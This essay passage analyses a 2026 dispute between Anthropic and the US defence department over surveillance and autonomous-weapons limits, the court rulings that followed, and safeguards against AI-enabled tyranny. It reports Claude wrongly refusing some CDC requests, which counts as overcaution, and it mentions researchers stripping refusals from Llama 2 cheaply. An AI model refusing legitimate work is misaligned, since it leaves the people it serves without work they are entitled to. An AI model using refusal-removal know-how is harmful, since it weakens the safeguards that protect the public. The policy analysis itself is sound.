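Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's case in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that mass surveillance of Americans, where legal, is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current AI is too unreliable to choose targets alone, and that without proper oversight autonomous weapons cannot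 be trusted to show the judgement of professional soldiers.

The objection to autonomous weapons was partly temporary. Amodei said they might prove critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable, so better models and oversight could remove the objection. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, about 4% of the world's population. Neither limit was meant to protect against a world government, and neither would offer much protection against one.

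The department argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told officials they would have to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Michael feared that a disapproving supplier might disable its software. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

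Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department. Thayer accepts that a company can criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that if it reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be sure what their equipment will do. This is a serious point even for someone who mainly fears dictatorship, because a company able to refuse a tyrant can also overrule an elected government. Amodei himself counts AI companies among the possible abusers of powerful AI.

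The two sides may not have disagreed about any actual use. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out that mass surveillance is unlawful and that current autonomous weapons would probably break international law, so "any lawful purpose" arguably excluded both already. The clearest reason to doubt this is purchased data, which agencies consider lawful to buy. Also, under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, usually in secret, and a court might not hear about it for years.

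### What the government and the courts did

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because the department would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

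Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

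Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results. This account of the second ruling is based on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
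| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the department's whole justification was a four-page memo, and that the department had since dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first law but considered the second one broader. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

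Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

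Neither ruling decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or may let AI choose targets. Lin's ruling, which was more favorable to Anthropic, still left the department free to buy from another company.

### What other companies agreed to

The department soon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic and published extracts. These allow the department to use the AI for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause adds little protection, because the department's directive does not require human control of every strike and the department can change it.

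After public criticism, OpenAI and the department strengthened their terms by banning intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with purchased data. The ban goes beyond what the law requires on the point that Amodei had raised. Its acceptance suggests that the department may have objected less to the limit itself than to Anthropic having the final say. OpenAI also said that it would run its own safety systems and keep its staff involved. In an internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

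Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, according to press reports. The Information reported in April that Google's agreement advises against both disputed uses without proper human oversight but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

A single company's refusal therefore set the department's work back by a few months. Refusal would restrain a government only if every company with a good enough model refused, and each would know that a rival could take the contract. Soldiers who consider disobeying an order have the same problem, but a government can replace a software supplier faster than it can replace an army.

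### Who can withhold a model

A government can also cut off a company's customers. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two models. Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, but Americans lost access too. Until the end of the month, access anywhere in the world depended on a decision in Washington. A government whose police relied on the models would have lost them too, whatever its contract said.

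A supplier has this power only over models that run on its own computers. Lin found that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a copy of Claude that the Defense Department already has on its own systems. It can only decline to provide the next version. That threat matters to a military with rivals, because an older AI may lose to a newer one, but a singleton, which has no rivals, could keep running the old version.

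The order also suggests how a technological monopoly might operate. The United States withdrew two models worldwide without attacking anyone or seizing a data centre. It could do so because the company was within its jurisdiction. It could not have recalled models that people had already downloaded, and other companies went on selling theirs. A ruler who controlled every supplier could deny advanced AI to any region that disobeyed, and nobody could cut off the ruler's own access.

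### Rules for legitimate use and shared control

Several researchers have proposed stronger safeguards than these contracts. A demanding test of each is whether it would still work under a ruler who writes the law and controls the only supply of advanced AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who described how AI could enable coups, want governments and AI companies to agree in advance on what counts as legitimate use. In their proposal, government AI would not serve partisan interests, and no one person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The armed forces would buy their systems from several companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's products would not affect every system. Outside auditors would check for such loyalties, and companies would share information about their most capable systems with several independent bodies.

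These rules would be most useful before anyone had secured world power. A general planning a coup would need to get around the auditors and subvert several suppliers at once. A ruler who already held world power would own all the suppliers and employ the auditors, so any audits that continued would protect the ruler instead of the public.

Under shared control, military AI acts on certain orders only if several people approve. Suppose an order to attack civilians needs approval from three members of a panel of five, and each member independently has a 20% chance of agreeing. The order then has about a 6% chance of going through. If the ruler can replace members who refuse with people who also have a 20% chance of agreeing, the order will eventually go through, after the ruler has tried only about 15 people on average.

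In 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line carried out the order. The two refusals still caused a public outcry that helped bring Nixon down within a year, because Congress, the courts and newspapers were free to react.

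Shared control can therefore survive a powerful ruler only if people other than the ruler choose the panel and the weapons recognise only members appointed that way. Engineers could build this restriction into the weapons, but it would last only as long as the ruler could not order other engineers to remove it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be designed to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it, and that this matters most when agents do the government's work. The paper warns about "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their employer and indifferent to the law. American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, and a government that replaced them with henchmen would remove that check. Law-following AI might strengthen the check, because it would not fear prison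 or need to wait for others to refuse first.

Refusals built into a model can restrain a government in a way that Anthropic's contract did not. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Those refusals were a mistake, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. But they took effect immediately, without a lawsuit or anyone at Anthropic knowing about the requests beforehand.

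The same episode shows why a government may not want such a model. An AI that judges legality will sometimes be wrong, and an error in a war could kill people. In the United States, the appeals court's ruling also means that if a company trains a model to refuse orders the department considers lawful, the department could treat that as manipulating the product to stop it working, even if the company's intentions were good.

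Law-following AI would be a strong obstacle to an ordinary coup, which breaks the law openly. It would be less effective against someone who took power through procedures that looked legal. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. Storm troopers filled the building, and the Communist members were under arrest or in hiding. An AI bound by German law would have had to decide whether the vote was valid, and many German judges and officials decided that it was.

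A ruler who writes the law has little reason to fear an AI that follows it. The ruler can make criticism a crime and order the AI to arrest critics, and it will comply more reliably than human police would. An AI that follows the law could even make the regime more secure, because a plot to remove the ruler would also be illegal.

Developers could instead train the AI to obey a fixed constitution and ignore later laws that violate it. A ruler with a copy of the model could try to retrain it to drop the constitution. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing. Developers may find ways to make refusals harder to remove, but a ruler with the world's only AI industry could spend far more, or build a new model that doesn't refuse.

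If the training did hold, machines that refused every change to the constitution would refuse good changes as well as bad ones. If someone had built them to protect the American Constitution of 1789, they would have protected slavery and ignored the amendment that abolished it. To avoid this, the machines would have to accept amendments that people had freely agreed to and reject those that a ruler had forced through, a judgement that many German officials got wrong in 1933.
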